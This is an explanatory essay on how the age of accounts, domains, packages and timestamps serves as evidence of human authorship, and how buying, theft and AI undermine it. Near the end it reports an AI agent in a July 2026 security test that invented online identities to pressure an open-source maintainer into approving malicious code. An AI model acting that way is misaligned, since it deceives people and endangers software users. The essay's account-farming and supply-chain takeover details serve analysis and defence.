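In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer quickly break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Estimates of the resources needed have fallen. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated in 2025 that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits, but the largest number anyone has factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21. Breaking a 256-bit curve should take a smaller machine than breaking RSA-2048. According to the site, NIST plans to discourage RSA-2048 in 2030 and forbid it in 2035.

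Hash functions are much less vulnerable to quantum computers than RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, reduces the work of finding a second preimage from 2^*n* steps to about 2^(*n*/2), which is 2^128 for SHA-256 and 2^80 even for SHA-1. The steps must run one after another, so sharing the work among a million machines makes it only a thousand times faster. If each machine could compute a million SHA-1 hashes a second, a million of them would need almost 40 million years. A large quantum computer would therefore make nearly every unrenewed token with an RSA or elliptic-curve signature unreliable, but it would not undermine timestamps in newspapers and Bitcoin.

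Renewed stamps will depend on the new signature schemes, and doubts arose about one family of them on 30 November 2026. ML-DSA, a scheme in this family, relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found a much faster quantum algorithm for some of these problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who had seen the results in advance, published its view the same day.

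CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the standards still hold. The new attack's speed-up appears as the individual building blocks of the lattice grow, but ML-DSA keeps its blocks at a fixed size of 256 and gains strength by using more of them. Against the smallest version of ML-DSA, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than known attacks need. The panel expects the attack to improve and doesn't know whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

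NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to switch to them faster. Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect those standards.

The lattice results affect almost no old timestamps, because hardly any authority used lattice signatures before the cutoff. They matter for choosing an algorithm for a renewal that should last until 2045 or beyond. NIST has also approved SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions. Its signatures are large, roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes each, but they would add little storage for an archive that renews one root for a million files. A chain with an ML-DSA stamp in one record and an SLH-DSA stamp in the other would follow both the panel's advice and that of Gondrom and colleagues.

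Past failures give some idea of how much warning to expect. Cryptographers had twelve years between the first shortcut for attacking SHA-1 and the first collision, which was ample time to renew timestamps. But in December 2026 the public got a warning with no details, and the discoverers already had the attack.

### Computations that nobody can hurry

Some cryptographers have looked for timestamps that need no authority, newspaper or ledger. They propose to show that a file is old by demonstrating that somebody has been computing on it for a long time.

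The simplest version is a chain of hashes. The owner hashes the file, then hashes each result in turn. Each step needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. A processor core that computes ten million hashes a second completes about 315 trillion steps in a year. A chain ten times that long is evidence that the file is about ten years old.

A proof of sequential work lets a sceptic check ten years of work without repeating it. Mohammad Mahmoody, Tal Moran and Salil Vadhan proposed the method in 2013, and Bram Cohen and Krzysztof Pietrzak simplified it in 2018. The owner commits to all the intermediate results in a Merkle tree, whose root determines which steps the owner has to reveal, so the owner can't pick them. If a cheat skipped a tenth of the work, 150 random checks would all miss it about once in 7 million tries. A cheat can try again for a luckier selection,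 so practical schemes need more checks.

A verifiable delay function is a related tool that gives a single correct answer with a short proof. The usual version starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*. With *N* = 77 and a start of 3, the results are 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, and the tenth is 4. But anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a shortcut to get the tenth result from 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which also leaves 4. Unlike a hash chain, this version therefore gives a secure delay only if nobody knows the factors of *N*. A quantum computer would find them, and RSA-896 has shown how far ordinary computers have come at factoring.

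Both methods measure only how much computing has been done, and a forger may have a faster machine. In 1999 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, set a squaring puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor, and a team with specialised hardware was about to finish the same job after two months of computing. If a forger's chip is *s* times as fast as the one a sceptic assumes, a computation that seems to have taken ten years took only 10/*s* years. In December 2026 a chip two and a half times as fast would be enough to make a four-year-old text from ChatGPT's first weeks look ten years old.

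The computation also has to keep running. If the owner stops it after ten years and shows the result five years later, the result is evidence of only ten years, unless something else dates when it stopped. One chain can cover millions of files under a single root, so the electricity is affordable, but a person or institution has to look after the machine for decades.

These methods can't help with old material, because the computation has to start while the file is new. If the owner of the dishwasher post starts a chain today, in 2036 it will show only that the post existed in 2026, four years after the cutoff.

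## What does it cost to buy an established account, domain or title?

Getting a new account past phone verification costs about ten cents on most social networks. An old account with few followers costs perhaps twenty dollars, and one with a large audience costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars. An expired domain can cost no more than the yearly registration fee. One person took over a widely used software package just by offering to maintain it.

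The buyer of an account, domain or title gets control of it along with its old dates, often without any outward sign that it has changed hands.

### A new identity for ten cents

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone to confirm that a person is registering. This makes Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many fake identities, slightly more expensive. Vendors get around the check with SIM farms, banks of thousands of SIM cards that receive the codes for paying customers.

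In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these codes in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. They found 17 vendors, kept the ten with the most traffic, and use four at a time to calculate prices. Their data run from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that a verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Worldwide, codes for X and Instagram averaged $0.10 and codes for Amazon $0.12.

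WhatsApp ($1.02) and Telegram ($0.89) accounts cost far more. They are tied to a visible phone number, so anyone who wants to look local has to buy a local number. On Facebook, few users would notice that an account posting about American elections was registered in Russia. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for platforms like Facebook and Instagram.

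These prices are for a code, which doesn't always produce a working account. The researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms block. At 21%, a customer who got no refunds would pay for nearly five codes per account, which would still total well under a dollar on most platforms.

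### Thirty-eight thousand listings

Existing accounts cost much more. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, collected 38,253 listings from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The table compares the median asking prices in those listings with the University of Cambridge figures for a new code.

| Platform | Code for a new account, average | Existing account, median asking price |
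|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 (given for Meta) | $14 |
| X | $0.10 | $17 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | $298 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $755 |
| YouTube | Not given | $759 |

The price gap is mostly what buyers pay for an audience. Sellers who stated a follower count claimed a median of 26,998 on Instagram and 25,700 on YouTube. The researchers found medians of 8,362 and 8,460 on the profiles that listings linked to. The two sets of accounts overlap but aren't the same, so the difference doesn't prove that sellers lied.

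The overall median was $157 in the paper's opening summary but $120 in its conclusion. Asking prices totaled about $64 million, but 345 listings above $20,000 made up $38 million of that. One seller asked for $5 million.

Beluri and colleagues also looked for scams among some 205,000 posts from the 11,457 accounts they could link to a profile. Software sorted the English posts into 86 groups by subject, and the researchers read 25 posts from each. They judged 16 groups to be scams, with about 18,800 posts from 3,769 accounts, a third of those linked. Cryptocurrency schemes were the largest category.

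A third is probably too high. The researchers counted whole groups based on a sample, and about a quarter of the posts were "engagement bait", which included greetings and motivational phrases. They also didn't know which accounts had been sold, so a scam post could have come from either the seller or a buyer.

### What buyers pay

Asking prices are a poor guide to sales, and some listings are fraudulent. *An open market for buying and selling social media accounts!* (Wright, 2026), a *Financial Times* report published in Arabic by the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*, describes the case of Kevin Scanlan, whose YouTube channel has 72,000 subscribers. Viewers who were suspicious told him that strangers had put the channel up for sale, apparently for a few hundred dollars. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, analysed a WhatsApp group offering TikTok accounts and concluded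 that nobody could verify how many had been sold.

Better figures come from Fameswap, a marketplace that holds the buyer's money until the seller hands over the account. Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) checked it daily from late October 2024 to the end of March 2025 for *Chameleon Channels*. They found 2,930 completed transactions. The 1,590 with public prices totaled $1.16 million, an average of $731, while the average asking price across listings was $5,400. The researchers suspect that the sales with public prices were mostly of smaller, cheaper accounts. If so, the gap overstates how much sellers lower their prices.

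Fameswap charges a 3% fee with a minimum of $50, which makes it impractical for a $20 account. Cheaper sales appear on another marketplace, DealBaron. Wright reports that Cuevas counted about 6,300 sales there between June and December 2025, worth $1.4 million in total, at prices from $5 to $19,000. The average price was about $220. Cuevas thinks DealBaron accounts for only a small part of the trade, because many deals happen in private forums and messages.

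In March 2026 the owner of MonkeyLogic, an Instagram account that explained the news through a cartoon monkey, sold it for $6,000. It had more than 390,000 followers, so the price was about $15 per thousand. Within weeks the buyer, a Lithuanian entrepreneur, was using it to sell digital products. The buyer told Wright that it earned about $2,000 in its first two weeks. By July the account was no longer available on Instagram.

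### How often an account becomes something else

A YouTube channel keeps the same identifier when its owner changes its name, description and videos, which let Cuevas and colleagues follow 4,641 channels listed on Fameswap. During the study, 1,024 of them switched to an unrelated identity, typically about a month after the listing. Slightly more than half of those then posted political, religious, financial or similar content, which either falls under YouTube's rules or often appears alongside content that does. Their subscriber numbers rose on average after the change, so most subscribers either didn't notice or didn't mind.

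Followers sometimes notice when an account changes purpose. In 2022, more than 22,000 people in Paraguay found themselves following a ruling party account that had previously published information about vaccination sites. Its owners removed it within days, amid allegations that somebody had sold it.

To find out how common this is outside the marketplaces, the researchers compared two snapshots of about 1.4 million YouTube channels, one from around January 2025 and the other from March. They estimate that 0.25% had become unrelated channels in between. At a steady rate, that would be about 1% of channels a year and nearly 10% over a decade.

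The figure includes creators who reinvented their own channels and leaves out buyers who kept the old name and style. Those buyers pose a greater risk to a reader who relies on an account's history. According to Wright, some buyers pay extra for a manual on how to run the channel as before.

### How much of the price is age?

DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of shops that sell accounts, gives the clearest figures for how much age alone adds to an account's price. In August 2026, one shop asked $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one, or $40 for five new accounts and $95 for five old ones. At the bulk rate, a thousand old accounts would cost $19,000 and a thousand new ones $8,000, compared with about $100 for a thousand verification codes. DomainTools attributes the higher price to the trust that old accounts have built up and to platforms' filters, which are stricter with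 new accounts. The survey gives no age for an "old" account and no evidence that anyone paid $20.

OFM Insider, an anonymous guide for marketers, puts the 2026 price of a Reddit account with 5,000 karma at roughly $65, and that of a four-year-old account with 70,000 karma at about $150. Karma is Reddit's measure of how well other users have received someone's posts. The source is weak, and the second account is older and has more karma, so we can't tell how much of the price difference is due to age.

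Some sellers ask high prices for accounts with little history. One seller on Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses, asked $11,000 for a two-month-old Spanish-language Facebook page that used AI to produce its posts. The page had 60 posts, 157,000 followers and a stated profit of $1,600 a month, so the price was about seven months' profit.

Most accounts on the market are fairly young. Beluri and colleagues found that over 70% of the accounts they could date had been created in the previous three and a half years, or since about the end of 2020. Their figures for older accounts don't quite agree. In one place they say that less than 25% were created between 2005 and 2020, and in two others that 30% date from before 2020. The share created before the cutoff of 30 November 2022 must be higher than either figure, because the three and a half years include almost two years before ChatGPT.

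Cuevas and colleagues found a similar pattern on YouTube, where the oldest video on Fameswap channels that changed identity was on average 20 months old, compared with 132 months in a random sample of ordinary channels. However, new owners often delete old videos, so some of these channels may be much older than they look. Their buyers would have paid for the subscribers and discarded the history.

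### How old accounts reach the market

An aged account is one sold or valued for its old creation date or past activity. Some, like MonkeyLogic, come from the people who built them. These accounts have genuine old posts, and their former owners usually handed over the email address and password willingly, so nobody is likely to complain to the platform.

Other accounts on sale are stolen. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* (2025) counted more than 100 newly registered domains offering aged or already verified accounts, which it says sellers often obtain by hacking or phishing. In its 2026 survey, the company calls the sale of old Reddit accounts with high karma "near-certain evidence" of theft. That goes too far, since some owners sell willingly, but stealing a password is much faster than earning karma honestly, which takes years. OFM Insider prices stolen Reddit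 accounts at only $5 to $10, probably because the rightful owner may take the account back.

Account farmers create accounts in bulk and leave them idle. According to DomainTools, they wait months, until the accounts can get past filters aimed at newcomers. These accounts are the easiest to recognise because their history is empty. An account created in 2015 that first posted in 2026 gives a reader almost no evidence about who is behind it.

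### Is the old stock running out?

Accounts and timestamps from before the cutoff are both in fixed supply. If people wanted such accounts as evidence of a human author, the price of the accounts should rise as the stock shrinks.

Most aged accounts can't sell for much more than it costs to buy accounts and hold them, because farmers would respond to a higher price by setting more aside. Suppose, with invented rates, that a farmer buys accounts at $9, loses 20% of those remaining each year to suspension, and wants a 10% annual return. Each surviving account must then sell for 9 × (1.1 ÷ 0.8)^*n* dollars after *n* years, which is about $12 after one year, $17 after two and $32 after four. At these rates, $20 is about right for an account left idle for two and a half years.

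Waiting cannot produce more accounts from before the cutoff, so their price has no such ceiling. An account from October 2022 would then sell for clearly more than one from January 2023, although they are almost the same age. The published prices are not detailed enough to confirm this or rule it out. The Cambridge index is a daily series, but it covers codes for new accounts. Beluri and colleagues collected five months of listings in 2024, and DomainTools recorded one shop's prices in one month.

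Established accounts may not become scarce for a long time. Facebook alone had nearly three billion monthly users in late 2022. If one in a thousand of those accounts came up for sale, there would be about three million, nearly 80 times as many as all the listings that Beluri and colleagues found on five platforms. An account can also be sold more than once. Cuevas estimates, according to Wright, that about 40% of the YouTube channels on offer at Fameswap had changed identity at least once.

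The stock of established accounts does shrink. About 20% of the accounts that Beluri and colleagues tracked had disappeared when they checked, including nearly half of those on TikTok and Instagram, though some owners may have deleted or renamed theirs. Since December 2023, Google has also been deleting personal accounts unused for two years. But theft can bring dormant accounts onto the market faster than platforms delete them, and the buyers in these studies mostly wanted followers or a way past a filter, which newer accounts can also provide.

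### Closed titles and expired domains

A publication's name can stay in use after its staff have left. The Hairpin, an American website known for women's writing, closed in 2018. WIRED reported in early 2024 that a Serbian entrepreneur, Nebojša Vujinović Vujo, had acquired its domain and was filling it with AI-generated articles. Some of the old pieces were still up, with the writers' names replaced. Vujo told the magazine that he ran more than 2,000 sites.

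The Unofficial Apple Weblog, which closed in 2015, came back in July 2024 under a new owner. The site published AI-written articles under the names of former staff, with invented portraits. Christina Warren, one of the former staff, objected publicly, and the site then changed the names. Until then, a reader who remembered the blog and looked up its domain would have found that it had been in use since 2004 and seen familiar writers' names on the articles.

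Neither title's purchase price is public, but domains can be very cheap. When the owner of a .com domain stops paying, the company that registered it usually allows a few weeks for late renewal. The owner then has 30 days to recover the name for a higher fee, and five days after that anyone can register it for roughly ten dollars a year. These companies usually auction the desirable names before then. Bidders pay more for a name that many other sites link to, because search engines treat links as a sign of quality.

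A domain that lapses completely gets a new creation date in the public registration records when someone registers it again, but a domain bought at auction before deletion normally keeps its original one. A buyer can therefore acquire a domain whose records still show a creation date of 2004. Web archives are a better way than registration records to detect such a purchase, because the snapshots will usually show the old site stopping, then a gap or a parking page full of advertisements, and then a different site.

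In March 2024, Google responded to this trade by changing its search rules to treat "expired domain abuse" as spam. The policy covers buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to push low-value content up the search results. Google's reason was that visitors may think the new content is part of the older site. One of its examples is casino pages on a website that used to belong to a primary school. Google still allows people to put a worthwhile new site on an old domain, so it has to infer the buyer's purpose from what the buyer publishes.

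The rule makes an old domain less valuable to someone who wants search traffic. It doesn't help readers who arrive through an old link, a bookmark or a citation, and it doesn't restore the original writers' names. Google acted against renting at the same time, and since May 2024 it has penalised established sites that host other companies' pages to lend them the site's search ranking.

### Packages and browser extensions

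A person who buys software can also acquire its existing users. Browsers automatically update extensions, which are small programs that add features to the browser, so an extension's buyer can deliver new code to every user within days. Chrome requires users' consent only if the new version needs additional permissions.

In January 2014, the Indian technology writer Amit Agarwal described selling a browser extension that helped people subscribe to news feeds. Agarwal had written it in about an hour, and it had more than 30,000 users. A stranger offered a four-figure sum, roughly three to 33 cents per user, and Agarwal accepted. About a month later, the new owner released an update that inserted advertising into the pages people visited.

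The Great Suspender, an extension with more than two million users that saved memory by putting idle tabs to sleep, followed the same course. Its developer sold it in 2020 to a buyer who has never been publicly identified. Google removed it from the Chrome store in February 2021 because it contained malware.

Sometimes control of an established project costs nothing. In 2018 Dominic Tarr no longer wanted to maintain event-stream, a free package he had written, which programmers were downloading nearly two million times a week. A volunteer offered to take over and Tarr agreed. The volunteer made ordinary improvements, then added a component with hidden code that tried to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet.

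Website owners loaded a useful script directly from the domain polyfill.io, so whoever controlled the domain could change the code that ran in their visitors' browsers. A Chinese company, Funnull, bought the domain in February 2024. In June, security researchers reported that the script was sending some visitors to scam sites and that more than 100,000 websites were using it.

An append-only log of software releases would not have prevented any of these, because the new owner's release is also a genuine entry under the same name as the honest ones.

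### Fifty bought stars

Some buyers pay only for a sign of popularity, not a whole history. On GitHub, where programmers publish code, users can star a project, and developers often look at its star count before choosing software. Sellers offer stars for as little as ten cents each.

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether bought stars work. They chose 100 packages at random from 622 Python packages newly listed in April 2023, and people in their network starred all 100. For 25 of these, they also bought 50 stars each from a commercial seller, which would cost $125 in total at ten cents a star. The typical package with bought stars reached 69 stars, while the typical package in the comparison group had none.

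The stars had no discernible effect on downloads at any point up to October 2023. They also had no measurable effect on how many people copied the code, reported problems or offered improvements. In a second experiment the researchers used a script to download each of 4,823 packages 100 times. A month later the typical package in this group was about 75 downloads ahead of the packages left alone. Four months later the gap was about the same, so the inflated count had not attracted more users.

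All the bought stars came from accounts created around 20 April 2023, about three weeks before the purchase, so the seller evidently saw no need for aged accounts. The median star count for those 25 packages later fell back to 22, so GitHub seems to have removed the bought stars.

Shen and colleagues warn against concluding that faked popularity is harmless. Fifty stars is a small number, the packages were obscure, and a few extremely popular packages made average downloads too erratic to rule out a large effect. Experiments on Kickstarter, Wikipedia and other sites had found that small early endorsements bring later success. Programmers have a stronger reason than most people to look beyond a measure of popularity, since a bad package can break their own work, and they can read the code.

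The researchers expect packages to get less scrutiny when AI agents choose them with little human oversight. They did not test this, but they suggest doing so by showing agents identical packages with different star counts, which would not require deceiving real developers.

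## What does AI do to account histories that were never sold?

An old account can become a poor guide to human writing even if nobody sells or steals it, because its owner can start posting AI text. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the AI share of new writing ranged from about 2% of replies on Reddit to 40% of the articles by ten American newspaper reporters, whom researchers had picked because they used AI heavily.

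AI also makes it much easier to build a convincing history from nothing, but it can't change when the account was opened. An account opened today will be only a year old in December 2027.

### Ten reporters before and after ChatGPT

A newspaper byline works much like an account, since readers judge a new article partly by the reporter's earlier ones. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in summer 2025. The commercial detector Pangram classed 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated.

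The researchers chose ten reporters who had published before November 2022 and had at least three flagged articles from that summer. They gathered all the articles by these reporters that they could find online, 20,132 from 14 newspapers. Pangram flagged almost none of the articles from before ChatGPT, 15.7% of those from 2023, 36.1% from 2024 and 40.4% from 2025. One reporter's share had reached 90.1% by 2025, while another's was about 2.3%. None of the ten disclosed using AI to readers.

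Detector errors can't explain a rise of this size. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before December 2022, an error rate of 0.10%. The reporters' own early articles are a better check, because a writing habit that fooled the detector in 2025 would probably have fooled it in 2019 too.

The exact percentages are less certain. Some of the team work for Pangram's maker, and of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, a rival detector, GPTZero, classed 108 as human. Even if Pangram was wrong about all 108, and wrong at the same rate about the ten reporters' articles, their AI share for 2025 would still be about 32%.

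These ten reporters are exceptions. Only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the summer sample, about 4%, had any flagged article. On the opinion pages of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, veteran columnists had almost no AI text (under 0.5%), and most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

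One reporter in the summer sample appears to have republished stories from 2021 in 2025 with AI changes. Russell and colleagues recovered the earlier, human-written versions from the Wayback Machine. An account's owner can therefore also rewrite the older parts of its history.

### Do older accounts use less AI?

The best comparison of old and new accounts comes from GitHub. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). Most of their human examples dated from 2018. To get matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description. Given one AI function and one human function that it had not seen in training, the classifier rated the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

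The researchers also corrected for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it flags a share *d* of all functions, wrongly flags a share *h* of human ones and correctly flags a share *a* of AI ones. The true AI share is then

(*d* − *h*) ÷ (*a* − *h*).

If a detector of AI-written code flagged 32% of functions, with an 8% false-alarm rate and an 88% catch rate (all invented figures), the true share of AI-written functions would be (32 − 8) ÷ (88 − 8), or 30%.

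*Science* published the final version of the study in 2026. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the work, reports that AI's share of new Python functions in the United States rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024. According to Corvinus University, where one of the researchers works, newcomers to GitHub used AI in roughly 37% of their code and veterans in 27%.

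Daniotti and colleagues measured experience as the years since an account's first recorded activity, so this is close to a split by account age. A long GitHub history is weak evidence that a person wrote an account's new code, since it lowers the chance that AI wrote the latest function only from a little over one in three to a little over one in four. A reliable date from before 2022 is much stronger evidence that a person wrote an ordinary web page. The GitHub data stop at the end of 2024, and both shares are probably higher now.

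Account age seems to matter much more on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026) compares about 700 recent comments from newly registered accounts with about 700 from the site as a whole. Em dashes, arrows and similar symbols, which chatbots use heavily, appeared in 17.47% of the new accounts' comments and 1.83% of the site-wide sample. These symbols are a crude proxy for AI writing, since plenty of people type em dashes, and there is no baseline from before 2022. But a gap that large is hard to explain without chatbots, and some of the new accounts were posting strings of gibberish, as a broken bot would.

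The two sites probably differ because their AI users differ. Most of the GitHub developers were presumably real people who had adopted a new tool, which people with old accounts do too. Many of the new Hacker News accounts look like bots. Account age is good at catching new bots, but those from February 2026 that survive will have three-year histories by 2029.

### Reddit's low averages

Researchers have studied Reddit more than most platforms, but none of the studies here separates its users by account age. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a purpose-built detector that wrongly flagged 1.70% of human-written Reddit posts in testing. It flagged about 1.3% of real posts from January to November 2022, which is below that error rate, so there was almost no AI text in them. *Machines in the Crowd* gives the 2024 study's estimate for Reddit as around 2.5%, against roughly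 40% for Medium and Quora. Because the detector flagged 1.3% of posts even when there was almost no AI text, the real rise on Reddit was only a little over one percentage point.

*Machines in the Crowd* applies stricter criteria to 51 large communities between 2022 and 2024. It counts a comment as machine-made only if the detector Fast-DetectGPT gives a probability of at least 99% and the comment has at least 250 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That left 9 million of 38 million comments. Lowering the probability threshold to 95% doubled the estimate, so the totals depend heavily on the threshold chosen.

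The same paper attributes all the detected AI text to about 2% of active users, with AI writing 10% to 40% of those users' comments. The low average for the whole site therefore doesn't describe individual accounts, most of which had no detectable AI text.

Heavy AI users seem to be people with thin account histories. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, followed commenters on Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release. They couldn't confidently classify single comments as AI-written, so they tracked indicators such as length and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The shift towards machine-like writing was substantially stronger among people who had previously commented less. Past activity isn't the same as account age,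 but the result is consistent with the GitHub one.

Some researchers expected AI-written comments to spread fastest in communities where people ask for information, because users can easily paste in a chatbot's answer. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tests this with 223,775 comments from 149 communities. One detector showed machine-written comments falling by 5.7% in the information-seeking communities relative to the others, but it could reliably recognise only one model's comments. A second detector showed no difference. The study compares groups of communities, so it would miss a rise that was equal across all of them.

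The newest figures come from Pangram's maker, which analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension scrolled past over two months in 2026 (404 Media, *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*). On Reddit, 4.4% of posts and replies were flagged as AI, the lowest share of the five platforms. The share was 1.9% among replies and 11.6% among posts that start a discussion (PPC Land, *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*). Visokay and colleagues estimated an AI share of about 24% for web pages that August.

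The sample is not random, because it includes only posts seen by people who chose to install an AI detector and share their data. The analysis also left out anything under 50 words. Still, the gap between replies and opening posts is wide enough that an ordinary sampling problem is unlikely to explain it. For a Reddit reader, this means the dishwasher owner's replies to other people's questions are probably still the owner's own words, while a long new post under the same name deserves more doubt.

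LinkedIn had the most flagged content of the five platforms, even though most people there post under their own names beside their job histories. A real person with a true history can still use a chatbot to write their posts.

### Three years to win one maintainer's trust

Some people build account histories only to win someone's trust. The best-documented case predates AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its target was xz Utils, free compression software that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin was maintaining it as an unpaid hobby.

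The date the account was opened comes from *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, published on Securelist. The other dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024).

| Date | Event | Months since the account opened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2021 | Somebody opens the GitHub account JiaT75, under the name Jia Tan | 0 |
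| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends xz a first patch, a harmless settings file | 9 |
| April to June 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over | 15 to 17 |
| By 30 December 2022 | Tan can change the project's code directly | 23 |
| 18 March 2023 | Tan prepares a release for the first time | 26 |
| 23 February 2024 | Tan adds a hidden backdoor | 37 |
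| 29 March 2024 | The engineer Andres Freund reveals it publicly | 38 |

Tan did real work. Securelist counts more than 500 patches to several projects from early 2022 onwards, and Cox notes that the early ones for xz look fine even in retrospect. Collin came to depend on the help. In June 2022 he told the mailing list that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. "Dennis Ens" replied that Collin should be aware of his limits and pass the project on. A week later Collin wrote that Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

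The accounts that complained had almost no history. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. Anyone who had looked up the addresses might have become suspicious, but a volunteer answering complaints has little reason to investigate the people who send them.

The attacker, Tan, could publish new versions and controlled the project's web page. The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on affected machines without logging in. It reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two large Linux systems, before Freund found it about five weeks after Tan added it.

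Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, or whether the account belonged to an attacker from the start. Securelist reports that the malicious changes came at different hours from Tan's usual work, which might mean haste, a team behind the account, or a second person using it. In one of its scenarios, a contributor earned the access honestly and was then manipulated by others in early 2024. In that case the account's history was genuine, and reading all of it up to January 2024 would not have revealed a threat.

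### Kai Gritun's two weeks

On 1 February 2026 a GitHub account opened for "Kai Gritun", an AI agent. Over the next two weeks it submitted 103 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 95 repositories. Maintainers merged some of them into their projects.

That is more than seven pull requests a day. Tan's 500 or so patches were spread over about two years, and at Kai Gritun's pace they would have taken ten weeks. This comparison overstates the agent's speed, because a pull request is only a proposal and Tan's patches were finished. But even if maintainers rejected four proposals in five, the agent would have had 500 accepted changes within a year.

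Kai Gritun gained much less than Tan did. A merged patch means that a maintainer looked at one change and accepted it. It doesn't let the contributor approve other people's changes or publish a release, as Tan could after 26 months. The agent also averaged barely more than one proposal per repository, whereas Tan kept returning to the same overworked maintainer for over a year. The agent did get a public record of accepted work, which the next maintainer might take as a reason to trust the account.

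AI agents can also run the complaining accounts. During a July 2026 security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent invented online identities and used them to press an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had allowed open internet access and disabled some safety filters for the test. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute knows of no real-world harm.

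### Labour and calendar time

A good account history used to require both work and waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer needs two hours for each of 500 patches. Few people would spend those 1,000 hours, about half a working year, on a false identity unless the target was as valuable as xz. An agent removes most of that labour, but it can't make a GitHub account opened in 2026 appear to date from 2021.

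Requiring accounts to be old is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because one person can age many accounts at once. An attacker who wrote every patch by hand could perhaps maintain a few identities like Tan's. With agents, the same person could maintain hundreds, all reaching three years of history on the same day. An operator who began when ChatGPT came out would already have four-year-old accounts. A rule requiring contributors to have at least a year of history would have excluded Kai Gritun in February 2026, but it will not exclude the same account in February 2027 if the account is still active.

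Idle accounts are old but have no work to show. Before AI, anyone who revived one still had to do something convincing with it. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes a contributor who had virtually no GitHub activity from late 2018 until a couple of weeks before sending the project three pull requests. These corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. Anthropic's Claude had made the fixes and was credited as a co-author. The changes were correct, but Neil thought they were meant to pad a profile and closed all three.

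The owner had probably never sold that account, and its registration date was genuine. A maintainer who looked only at the account's age and latest work would have seen an experienced developer sending tidy patches. The gap of more than seven years in its activity showed that this impression was misleading. GitHub's servers set the dates on pull requests and comments, so nobody can fill the gap with activity backdated to 2021.

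Commits are an exception because Git lets people set the commit dates themselves. Few people would have written by hand years of backdated code that could survive a close look, but AI agents make this easier. Commits in the account's own projects are therefore the easiest part of a GitHub history to fake, while patches that other people accepted at the time are much harder.

Some ways of padding an account's history took little work even before AI agents became common. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Pursell, 2024) relays a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, that accounts were commenting on or approving pull requests that maintainers had closed long before. This made the accounts appear involved in projects where they had no real part. OpenSSF said the practice was already being used to build reputations, but it did not know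 whether anyone had used it in an attack. It advised maintainers to lock old discussions.

These accounts show that a contribution count was already a bad measure in 2024, because a click could raise it. Writing a working patch that a maintainer wanted still took effort then. Kai Gritun's merged pull requests suggest that this now takes little effort too, at least for small changes.

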